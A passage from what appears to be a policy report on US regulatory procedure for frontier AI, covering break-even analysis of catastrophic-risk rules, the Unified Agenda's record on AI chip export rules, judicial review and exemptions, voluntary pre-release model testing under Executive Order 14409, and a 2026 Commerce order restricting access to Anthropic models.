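The circular tells agencies to estimate the range of possible outcomes and, where they can, the probability of each. An agency then normally multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results to get an expected value. The figure of 10 deaths a year comes from this method.

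By default, the circular assumes "risk neutrality", meaning that only the expected value matters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as 10 certain deaths. Many people would consider the small chance of disaster worse, because a disaster could also overwhelm hospitals, damage the economy and destroy trust in public institutions. An agency can count these effects as additional harms if it has evidence for them. It can also depart from risk neutrality if it explains why. The 2023 version gave agencies more guidance on how to do this.

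The value of a statistical life also becomes less reliable as disasters get larger. Economists derive it from small risks to individuals, such as the extra wages workers accept for dangerous jobs. Multiplied by the US population, it comes to more than $4,000 trillion, over 100 times what the country produces in a year. No society could pay that amount, so the calculation is of little use in deciding how much a society should spend to prevent its own destruction.

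The result also depends on where the deaths would occur. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. If the 10,000 deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 400 would be in the United States, and the main benefit estimate would fall from $137 million to about $5.5 million a year, well below the threshold.

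When the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities, the circular allows an agency to describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is. It also tells agencies to consider whether to do more research before regulating, and to weigh the value of better information against the harm that could occur while they wait.

For frontier AI, a reporting rule may be the best way to do that research, because developers hold much of the relevant information, including the results of their own safety tests. BIS made a similar case in 2024, saying it wanted the reports partly so that the government could decide whether further action was necessary. The benefit of such a rule is better decisions by officials later, which are hard to value in dollars before anyone has seen the reports.

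### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

The disaster example assumes that a rule would reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000, but nobody knows whether it would. Car safety regulators can study thousands of crashes. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

This is a serious problem for a monetary threshold. If the reduction were 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be about $91 million and the rule would no longer qualify. No available evidence could distinguish between those two probabilities. An agency could choose the lower one to avoid a full analysis, or a much higher one to make its rule look valuable.

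Break-even analysis offers a partial answer. The agency calculates how much the rule would have to reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs, without estimating the probability itself. Circular A-4 recommends this method, also called threshold analysis, when important benefits are hard to quantify. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, another risk whose probability the government can't reliably estimate.

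The calculation divides the rule's yearly cost by the value of the harm that it is meant to prevent. At $13.7 million per life, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would do $137 billion in harm. The illustrations then give these results:

| Rule | Yearly cost | Reduction in yearly risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $0.75 million | About 1 in 183,000 |
| Audits | $40 million | About 1 in 3,400 |
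| Audits and a 30-day delay | $245 million | About 1 in 560 |

Officials can then ask whether a reduction of that size is plausible. This is easier than estimating the exact reduction, because people who disagree about its size may still agree on whether it exceeds the break-even point. Someone who thinks audits would cut the risk by 1 in 500 and someone who thinks they would cut it by 1 in 2,000 can both conclude that the audits are worth $40 million a year.

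The method still requires some estimate of the underlying risk, since a rule can't remove more risk than there is. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 100, the audits need to remove only about 3% of that risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, even audits that removed all of the risk would not save enough lives to justify their cost.

The result also depends on the size of the disaster. For one that killed a million people, the audits would break even if they reduced the risk by only about 1 in 340,000. A large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any cost, so an agency needs to explain how the harm could happen and how the rule would help prevent it. It should also apply the same test to less costly alternatives. A reporting rule that achieved most of the risk reduction would be a better choice than the audits, even if both passed the test.

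Break-even analysis helps an agency decide whether a rule is worth its cost, but it does not establish whether the rule has a yearly effect of $100 million, because it does not estimate the benefits. If a rule's main benefit is preventing a rare disaster, the agency would still have to classify the rule by its costs, a rough estimate of its benefits, or the novelty of the issues it raises.

### The paperwork test with fewer than ten developers

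OMB's regulations mostly prevent the Paperwork Reduction Act's ten-person test from exempting frontier AI, even though there may be fewer than ten frontier developers.

If the country had only eight frontier developers, a rule requiring all of them to report would still meet the test, because it would be a rule of general applicability. It would also apply to any company that entered the industry later.

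Suppose the agency issues no rule and instead sends the same questions to all eight developers. The regulations presume that a request to all or a "substantial majority" of an industry involves ten or more people. The agency could try to rebut this presumption by showing that there are only eight companies and that nobody else will have to answer. But going ahead without OMB's approval would be legally risky, since a company might refuse to respond and argue that the government could not penalise it.

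If the agency wrote to only three of the eight, neither provision would apply and the agency would generally not need approval. It would have to count everyone it asked over 12 months, including a developer's separately incorporated subsidiaries if it could reasonably expect the developer to pass the questions on to them. Contractors that a developer hired to help it respond would not count. An agency could therefore investigate a few companies quickly, but it could not easily build a permanent reporting system for the whole industry this way.

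A low-cost reporting rule is therefore more likely to trigger the paperwork test than the money test, although the paperwork test does not lead to a full cost-benefit analysis. An agency may also already have the approval it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to collect its AI reports under an existing approval for surveys of defence-related industries, and it believed that the extra 5,000 hours would not require changing that approval's burden estimate.

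## What does a published regulatory agenda contain, and how well does it predict the rules that follow?

The Unified Agenda is a fair guide to which large rules US federal agencies are preparing but a poor guide to when they will arrive. Its recent record on AI is even weaker. Between September 2025 and November 2026, the title, stage and date of the planned replacement for the main Biden-era rule on AI chip exports all changed, and the rule eventually issued had different contents and a different identifier number.

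### What an entry contains

The agenda has appeared in the *Federal Register* since 1983 and online since 1995. The Regulatory Information Service Center, a small federal office, compiles it for OIRA from agencies' submissions and explains its fields in the *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026).

Each entry has a title and a regulation identifier number, whose first four digits show which part of the government is responsible (0694 is BIS). These are the other fields that matter most to someone following AI rules:

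| Field | What the agency reports |
|---|---|
| Priority | How significant it expects the rule to be |
| Major | Whether the rule meets the test in the Congressional Review Act |
| Legal authority | The statute or executive order that authorises the rule |
| Legal deadline | Any date set by a statute or a court |
| Abstract | The problem, the need for federal action and, where available, the alternatives |
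| Timetable | Past steps and an expected date for at least the next one |
| Executive Order 14192 designation | Whether the rule is regulatory, deregulatory, exempt, waived or other |
| Contact | The name and phone number of an official who knows the rule |

The priority field has five possible labels. "Economically significant" matches the first test in Executive Order 12866. "Other significant" covers the remaining rules that the agency expects OIRA to review, along with any that the agency head considers a priority. An AI reporting rule like the one BIS proposed in 2024 would probably get this label. The other labels are "substantive, nonsignificant", "routine and frequent", and a catch-all category for administrative and informational matters.

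The legal authority field is especially useful for AI regulation because it shows, before the agency publishes any rule text, which statute the agency plans to rely on.

The timetable gives a month and a year, with zeros in place of the day, so "12/00/26" means December 2026. An agency that knows its next step but not the date can write "To Be Determined". If it doesn't know the next step either, it writes "Next Action Undetermined".

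Finally, the agency assigns each entry to one of five stages. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted the entries at each stage in the 2026 edition:

| Stage | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Prerule | The agency is deciding whether or how to regulate | 96 |
| Proposed rule | The next step is to publish a proposal or close the comment period on one | 1,437 |
| Final rule | The next step is a final rule, an interim final rule or another final action | 985 |
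| Long-term | The agency expects no action within 12 months | 808 |
| Completed | The agency has finished or withdrawn the rule since the last edition | 628 |

The first three stages make up the active list, which is the forward-looking part of the agenda. The completed list also includes rules that an agency began and finished between two editions, so a rule can first appear in the agenda after it has taken effect.

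The size of the completed list is a poor measure of how much agencies are doing. It fell to 37 entries in the fall 2024 edition, then rose to 910 in the next one, partly because the new administration withdrew rules it had inherited.

### The legal basis and the Regulatory Plan

A statute and an executive order require the agenda, and they cover different sets of rules. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to publish an agenda each April and October, but only for rules likely to have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. Section 4 of Executive Order 12866 extends the requirement to all regulations under development or review, except for categories the order exempts.

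A rule that applied only to a handful of large AI developers would usually fall outside the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Its place in the agenda would then depend on the executive order, which a president can change at any time. It would also be missing from the printed edition, which contains only the entries the Act requires. Neither the Act nor the executive order stops agencies from missing their dates or issuing rules they did not list, although the ten-for-one order now restricts unlisted rules.

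Section 4 also requires a Regulatory Plan, in which each agency describes the most important significant rules it expects to issue that year or later. The agency head must approve the plan personally. Plan entries are more detailed than ordinary agenda entries and include a statement of need, the legal basis, the alternatives, preliminary estimates of costs and benefits, and the size of the risk that the rule addresses. An entry for a frontier AI rule could be the first public statement of why an agency thought the risk justified regulation.

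The government usually publishes the regulatory plan with the fall agenda, but the 2026 plan came out in July. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) is mostly about deregulation and does not mention AI. It claims $211.8 billion in savings for fiscal year 2025 and projects $1.5 trillion for 2026.

AI appears in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which names three upcoming Bureau of Industry and Security rules as the bureau's most important for the year. One would replace the Biden-era rule on AI chips. The second would create a process for adding copper products to a tariff, and the third would loosen export controls on drones.

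The plan and the agenda do not match well. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, from the newsletter of the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the department's trade-related agenda entries. It puts what appears to be the same copper rule on the long-term list, which would mean BIS did not expect to act on it within 12 months. A drone rule with the same aim is already on the completed list. The department's statement also cites Executive Order 14094, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office, so officials evidently carried over some text from an earlier year without checking it.

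### Late and missing editions

The spring 2025 edition appeared in early September 2025, and the printed version followed on 22 September. The administration published no fall 2025 or spring 2026 edition. It posted the next one, called simply the 2026 edition, on 3 July 2026 and printed it on 14 August, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the administration has chosen to publish only one edition for the year, although the law requires two.

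A similar gap occurred in 2012, when the Obama administration published only one edition, shortly before Christmas. The current gap has mattered more to people who track regulation, because the ten-for-one order refers to the agenda. Analysts at the Competitive Enterprise Institute had used earlier editions to check whether the first Trump administration was meeting its two-for-one target. By mid-2026 they had largely given up waiting and counted significant rules in the *Federal Register* themselves, as they explain in *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*. That count can't show what agencies are planning.

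The 2026 edition has 2,518 active entries, 419 more than the spring 2025 edition, and 1,119 of its entries are new. Of its 173 active major rules, agencies labelled 74 as deregulatory and 45 as regulatory. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* suggests that the administration may have a sizeable number of new regulations in mind but wants to issue the deregulatory ones first. If so, the order in which entries appear is partly a political choice.

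### What studies have found about accuracy

An agenda can omit rules that the agency later publishes, or list rules that the agency publishes late or not at all. Most of the research concerns omissions.

In a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, Curtis Copeland, a specialist in federal rulemaking, checked whether the significant proposed rules that agencies published in 2008 after OIRA review had appeared in earlier editions of the agenda. He found that about three-quarters had already appeared in its proposed rule section. The agenda therefore gives companies useful but incomplete warning of large new rules.

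Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, reached a much less favourable result. About 70% of the proposed rules in their dataset, which they built directly from the *Federal Register* for 1983 to 2014, had not appeared in the agenda before publication.

The two results are compatible because Copeland looked only at significant rules, while Nou and Stiglitz also included minor ones, which are far more numerous. Agencies issue many routine rules, such as changes to fishing limits, at short notice and may see little reason to list them in the agenda. A frontier AI rule would probably count as significant, so Copeland's figure is the better guide to whether it would be listed, although the figure is old and covers a single year.

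Nou and Stiglitz also asked whether agencies left rules out on purpose, and found that agencies appeared to disclose strategically with respect to Congress but not the president. Changing priorities and emergencies could explain some omissions, but if they explained all of them, omissions should not depend on who controls Congress. One likely reason for the difference is that the president, unlike Congress, can see significant drafts through OIRA, so an agency gains little by keeping them off a public list.

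This pattern is relevant to AI because different parties will control Congress and the White House from January. An agency that expects hostile hearings over a planned AI rule has a reason to list it late or describe it vaguely. The study can't show that any particular omission was deliberate, because it infers motive from a pattern across many rules.

Copeland studied the subject again in 2015 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures. The Conference then adopted Recommendation 2015-1, which urged agencies, among other things, to update their plans between editions and to stop classifying rules as long-term while actively working on them. Misuse of the long-term list is harder to detect than a missing entry, because the agency can say it disclosed the rule.

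### AI entries in the 2026 edition

No field in the agenda marks a rule as being about AI. Readers can search the text of the online edition, but this works only if the agency described the rule clearly. Several BIS entries in the spring 2025 edition had titles such as "Revisions to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which could cover almost anything the bureau does.

The Commerce Department has the entries closest to frontier AI. The table compares their status in the two most recent editions, using the list in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) and the summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

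| Subject | Spring 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the Biden-era AI chip rule | Proposal due August 2025, with a separate rule to rescind the old one | Final rule expected within a year |
| Extra due diligence for sales of advanced chips | Final rule due October 2025 | Long-term |
| Foreign technology in data centres | Final rule stage | Long-term |
| Controls on advanced computing and chipmaking from October 2022 | Final rule stage | Final rule expected within a year |
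| Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory from December 2024 | Final rule stage | Final rule expected within a year |
| Easier licensing for some chip exports to China and Macau | No clearly matching title | Completed |

These rules concern who can buy chips and what equipment data centres can use. None would require a developer to test or report on a frontier model.

The two sets of controls from 2022 and 2024 are already in force as interim final rules. BIS has been planning to replace them with final versions for years, almost four for the 2022 controls. An entry can therefore stay at the final rule stage for a long time while companies already have to comply with the interim rule.

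The spring 2025 edition also listed the BIS proposal on reporting by AI developers at the final rule stage, more than seven months after President Trump revoked the order it was mainly based on. The entry was not necessarily wrong, because the final rule stage includes "other final action", which can mean a withdrawal. But someone who read it literally could have concluded that mandatory reporting was close. The summary of the 2026 edition doesn't mention the proposal, but this proves little because the summary covers only trade rules.

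The dates were unreliable too. At least four of the BIS rules with target dates between July and October 2025 reappear in the 2026 edition, still unfinished. BIS had moved three of them to the long-term list: the due diligence rule, one on rare earth minerals and one on several advanced technologies. The fourth was the AI chip replacement. Some target dates had already passed when the 2025 edition came out. Four rules from one bureau under a new administration are too few to estimate a general error rate, but they show that a single target date is not a reliable guide to when an agency will act.

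### The AI Diffusion rule and its replacement

BIS published the AI Diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips, with rules that varied by how much the United States trusted each country. It also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

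On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The agenda contained no sign of this, because the latest edition was still the Biden administration's from fall 2024.

The spring 2025 edition, published in September, listed the replacement as a proposed rule called "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide", so BIS would take comments before the rule became binding. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* pointed out that the August target date had already passed. The law firm speculated that the delay was due to the difficulty of defining "advanced AI" and to review by several departments. A second entry covered rescinding parts of the old rule and mentioned a "more streamlined framework" for deploying US technology abroad.

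The next public sign came from OIRA's website, which showed that OIRA had received a BIS rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026. The rule was named after the administration's AI policy plan of July 2025. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that it was a final rule rather than a proposal. The blog took its description of the rule from the spring 2025 agenda because no newer edition existed.

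Describing the rule as streamlined was misleading. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, after 15 days. The notice gave no reason. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, quoted a US official as saying that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) predicted a revised version "sooner rather than later", since the AI Action Plan was a large part of the administration's programme. Submission to OIRA is normally a stronger sign than an agenda entry that a rule is coming, because the agency has finished a draft, but this submission also failed to produce a rule.

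Meanwhile, the AI Diffusion rule was still legally in effect. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) assessed the press release's legal effect in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department argued that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking process and explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. But it concluded that the decision not to enforce was final, applied to everyone the AI Diffusion rule covered, and was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. No agenda had listed the decision not to enforce, which was the most important change to US policy on AI chip exports in 2025.

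The 2026 Regulatory Plan, published in July, listed the replacement under its third title, "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls", and the number 0694-AJ90. It was now an interim final rule that would formally rescind the AI Diffusion rule and set up the streamlined framework. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) interpreted the plan as setting a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

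BIS missed that date by seven weeks. On 19 November it published the rule on remote access to chips, which also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion rule that BIS had published 22 months earlier. The rescission removed the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept some provisions, including the worldwide reach of its controls on chips that foreign companies make with US technology. BIS had correctly predicted in its spring 2025 entry that it would rescind only "portions" of the rule.

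The rest of the November rule differed greatly from what BIS had listed. The rule was numbered 0694-AK50, so someone tracking 0694-AJ90 would not have found it. The agenda had described a framework for spreading US technology abroad, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly adds restrictions. Besides controlling remote access, it requires licences for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

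BIS also announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The agenda is organised by agency, and neither normally issues export controls, so a reader of the BIS entries would have had no reason to look to either for the next rule on AI chips.

As of December 2026, the AI Diffusion rule is almost entirely gone, but BIS does not appear to have issued the streamlined framework. The next edition of the agenda should show whether BIS still plans to.

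### The attempt at an agenda for AI alone

The first Trump administration tried to collect the government's plans for AI regulation more directly. In memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, issued in November 2020, OMB told agencies with regulatory powers to write a plan for AI and post it on their websites by 17 May 2021.

Each plan had to identify the statutes that gave the agency authority over AI, the information the agency already collected from companies about AI, the most important uses of AI in its field, and any existing rules that hindered those uses. OMB requested but did not require the part most like a regulatory agenda, a list of the AI rules the agency was planning or considering.

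Few agencies complied. For *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for published plans from 41 agencies and found five (12%). The Department of Health and Human Services produced the most thorough one.

The researchers counted only plans they could find in public, so some agencies may have prepared plans without posting them. The administration also changed midway between the memorandum and the deadline, and the new White House had less reason to press for its predecessor's project. Still, a count of five out of 41 suggests that a one-off instruction to publish is not enough. The Unified Agenda has a permanent office to compile it and a review body that can ask about missing entries, whereas M-21-06 left each agency to post its plan on its own website.

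A list of agencies' legal authorities could have been more useful for frontier AI than a list of planned rules. Most agencies were not preparing any AI rules in 2021, but Congress and the public could have learned from the first list which agencies believed they had the power to make such rules.

### The FCC disclosure proceeding

That question of power is now central to a possible federal disclosure rule for AI developers. In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on AI models. The FCC would consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.

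The FCC's timetable depended on the Commerce Department, which had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review identifying state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The FCC then had 90 days from that publication to open its proceeding. That deadline would have been 9 June if the department had published on its last permitted day, and later if the review came out late.

It is unclear whether the FCC had opened the proceeding by December 2026. The order requires the FCC only to consider a standard, so the proceeding could end without a rule. The FCC also has many slow-moving projects, with 107 of the 808 long-term entries in the 2026 agenda, more than any agency except the Fish and Wildlife Service.

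If the FCC plans a rule, its agenda entry must state the legal authority for it. The December order does not name a statute that gives the FCC power over AI models.

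## What do these procedures guarantee, and how can a government act without them?

In the United States, a company can sue an agency that skips public comment or fails to justify a rule, but not because the agency gave a rule the wrong significance label, missed a date in its agenda or left the rule out of the agenda. The government also has several lawful ways to act without taking comments first, and in 2026 it used at least three of them on advanced AI.

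### Duties that courts enforce

The leading case on arbitrary rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and the Supreme Court rejected the repeal because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency therefore has to justify repealing a rule as well as issuing one, so a later administration would have to justify canceling a rule on frontier AI.

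Anyone who sues must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. A developer that has to comply with a rule will usually have it. Someone who thinks the rule is too weak to prevent an AI disaster would struggle to show standing, because courts are reluctant to hear claims about harm that may never occur. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said that standing is usually much harder to show for people the government is not regulating.

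A court can also order an agency to act, but only if the law requires the action. In *A Community Voice v. EPA* (2017), an appeals court gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to propose a new standard for lead dust in homes, eight years after the agency had granted a petition for one. A citizen who wants an AI rule could similarly petition an agency and sue if it refused, although judges give agencies wide discretion to refuse.

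The narrower statutes vary in how they can be enforced. Since 1996, small businesses have been able to challenge an agency's analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, or its decision not to do one. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, a court can order an agency to write a missing cost statement but cannot strike down the rule for lacking it. The Paperwork Reduction Act mainly gives companies a defence against penalties for ignoring an unapproved form.

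### Duties that only officials enforce

Section 10 of Executive Order 12866 states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If OIRA accepts an agency's claim that a costly AI rule is not significant, a developer can complain to OIRA or to Congress but can't ask a judge to reclassify the rule. In *Michigan v. Thomas* (1986), a federal appeals court relied on a similar clause in President Reagan's earlier order to reject a claim that the EPA had violated that order.

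The order can still matter in court indirectly. Once an agency publishes a cost-benefit analysis and relies on it, the analysis becomes part of the record that judges examine. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, held in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012) that a serious flaw in such an analysis can make a rule unreasonable, though it upheld the rule in that case. A developer could use this argument against an economically significant AI rule. It would have less to attack in a rule that was significant only because it was novel, since the agency might not have quantified the rule's costs and benefits.

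White House review also can't override a statute. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), the Office of Management and Budget was still reviewing rules on hazardous waste tanks when Congress's deadline for them passed. The judge held that the office had no authority to delay rules past such a deadline.

Section 805 of the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of any decision or omission under that Act, including OIRA's decision on whether a rule is major. Most courts have read this bar broadly. In *Montanans for Multiple Use v. Barbouletos* (2009), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider a claim that the Forest Service had failed to submit a forest plan to Congress. A district court in Indiana had read the section more narrowly in 2002, as protecting only Congress's own decisions. On the majority view, GAO's finding that the Commerce Department should have submitted its decision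 not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule was useful to Congress but gave chip companies no legal claim.

The agenda has the least legal force. The Regulatory Flexibility Act allows an agency to ignore items on its agenda and act on others. Congress also left the agenda section off the list of provisions courts can review, so nobody could sue under the Act over the two editions the Trump administration never published. The ten-for-one order restricts rules not listed in the agenda, but only within the executive branch. Public Citizen challenged the earlier two-for-one version and lost in 2019 because it could not prove standing.

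### Good cause and interim final rules

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause" if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It has to explain its reasons in the rule, and courts examine them closely.

"Unnecessary" usually means the change is too minor for the public to care about. In January 2026, for example, a federal department repealed old rules on using government mail to help find missing children. It said in the Federal Register that the rules were outdated and confusing, and that removing them would benefit the public at almost no cost. President Trump had encouraged broader use of the exemption in April 2025 by telling agencies to use it to repeal regulations they considered unlawful.

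An emergency is the more likely ground for issuing a frontier AI rule without prior comment. Courts have accepted some security claims. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld rules that let the government revoke the licences of foreign pilots it considered a security risk. The government had issued them without prior comment after the September 11 attacks. But in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court struck down an interim rule that let engine makers pay a penalty to sell engines that broke pollution limits. The rule's main purpose was to rescue one manufacturer, Navistar, which the court did not consider an emergency.

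An agency also can't create the emergency by waiting. The Second Circuit made this point in 2018, when it rejected a highway safety agency's attempt to delay higher fuel economy penalties without taking public comment. If an agency had known about a dangerous AI capability for a year, it would have trouble arguing that it had no time for a 30-day comment period. It would have a much stronger case if testers had discovered the capability a week before the model's release.

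Agencies often use good cause to issue an interim final rule. If the agency later considers public comments and issues a final rule, that may cure the lack of earlier notice. The Supreme Court accepted that sequence in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020).

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) estimated that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. They often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond to them. Late comments may also have less influence, because companies have already spent money on compliance and the agency has to reverse itself to agree with a critic.

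### Export controls and the chip rule

Courts disagree about the scope of the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. Some ask whether public comment would have clearly undesirable international consequences, others whether the rule directly concerns the conduct of diplomacy. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the exemption did not cover a rule on asylum seekers at the Mexican border, even though the government was negotiating with Mexico at the time.

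In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio interpreted the exemption much more broadly, determining that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Judges don't have to accept his interpretation, and even under it, a rule requiring American developers to test models before releasing them at home would be hard to fit within the exemption.

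Export controls have a stronger exemption. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code removes most functions under the 2018 export control statute from the APA's rulemaking procedures and judicial review provisions. BIS therefore does not need good cause to issue an interim rule, and a company can't use the APA to challenge the rule as arbitrary.

A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made that argument after BIS restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company in 2022, holding that the APA did not apply and that the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute.

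The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly used this freedom for chip controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November, a month before comments closed. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) took effect on 2 December, three days before the comment period opened, and its docket listed only 13 comments. BIS can withdraw controls just as quickly. In autumn 2025 it issued an interim rule extending some restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then published a one-year suspension in the Federal Register about six weeks later.

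The chip rule of November 2026 followed the same pattern. Its licence requirement applies when a data centre gives Chinese or other restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

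The comment period may make little difference to companies that are already covered. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions. Comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to read them and change the requirement before the deadline. Companies will have to prepare licence applications before they know whether their objections have had any effect.

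A rule that is exempt from the APA can still be subject to White House review. The Federal Register's data, for example, lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 chip rule as significant. The president's staff can therefore review a chip rule closely even though courts have almost no role.

### Guidance that works like a rule

Agencies can publish guidance without notice and comment. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this applies even when an agency reverses an interpretation it has followed for years. But guidance can't impose new binding duties. If agency staff treat a document as binding, a court may decide it is really a rule and strike it down for lack of notice and comment, as the D.C. Circuit did with EPA guidance on air pollution monitoring in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000).

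The test is hard to apply because companies often follow guidance they could legally ignore. A developer that depends on government contracts, or expects to need an export licence, has good reason to follow an agency's recommendations.

The chip rule contains both new requirements and BIS's interpretation of older ones. BIS claims that an existing regulation requires a licence for some remote-access arrangements, for example when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It also tells companies that broke that regulation to report themselves. This could expose companies to penalties for deals they made before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

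### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

A voluntary agreement avoids most of these legal questions, because nobody has to sign it. President Trump adopted this approach for frontier models on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a system for testing models before release.

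Under the order, officials develop classified benchmarks to measure a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This coverage threshold uses a direct measure of cyber capability instead of training compute. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

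The Miami Herald reported that the administration discussed mandatory reviews before dropping the idea, and an earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital or software company denied early access could not rely on the order in court.

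The voluntary form is less transparent than an ordinary rule. An agency that set the same threshold by rule would generally have to disclose the technical studies it relied on. The D.C. Circuit sent a rule back to the Federal Communications Commission in 2008 partly because the agency had withheld parts of its staff's studies. Under Executive Order 14409, the benchmarks are classified, and outsiders have no chance to comment on whether the threshold is too high or too low.

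Agencies don't have to estimate what the reviews cost, either. A mandatory 30-day delay might cost enough to require a full regulatory impact analysis, but no analysis is required when a developer agrees to wait. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds substantial institutions, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window.

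### The order to Anthropic

Ten days after President Trump signed that order, the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory measure on one developer, Anthropic, through the letter that restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Export law often treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic, which had released Fable to the public only that week, blocked access for everyone.

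An agency can issue an order to one company without notice and comment, but the company normally has a right to an explanation that a court can review. In 2021, the Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of military-linked companies, which barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge blocked the decision because the department's evidence and reasoning were too weak, and the department soon removed Xiaomi from the list.

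Anthropic may not have had that option. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter relied on the 2018 export control statute, section 4821 would have ruled out an ordinary APA claim that the decision was arbitrary. Anthropic could still have argued that the department lacked the power to control access to a model in this way. It could also have raised a free speech claim, since an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning extends to access to an AI model.

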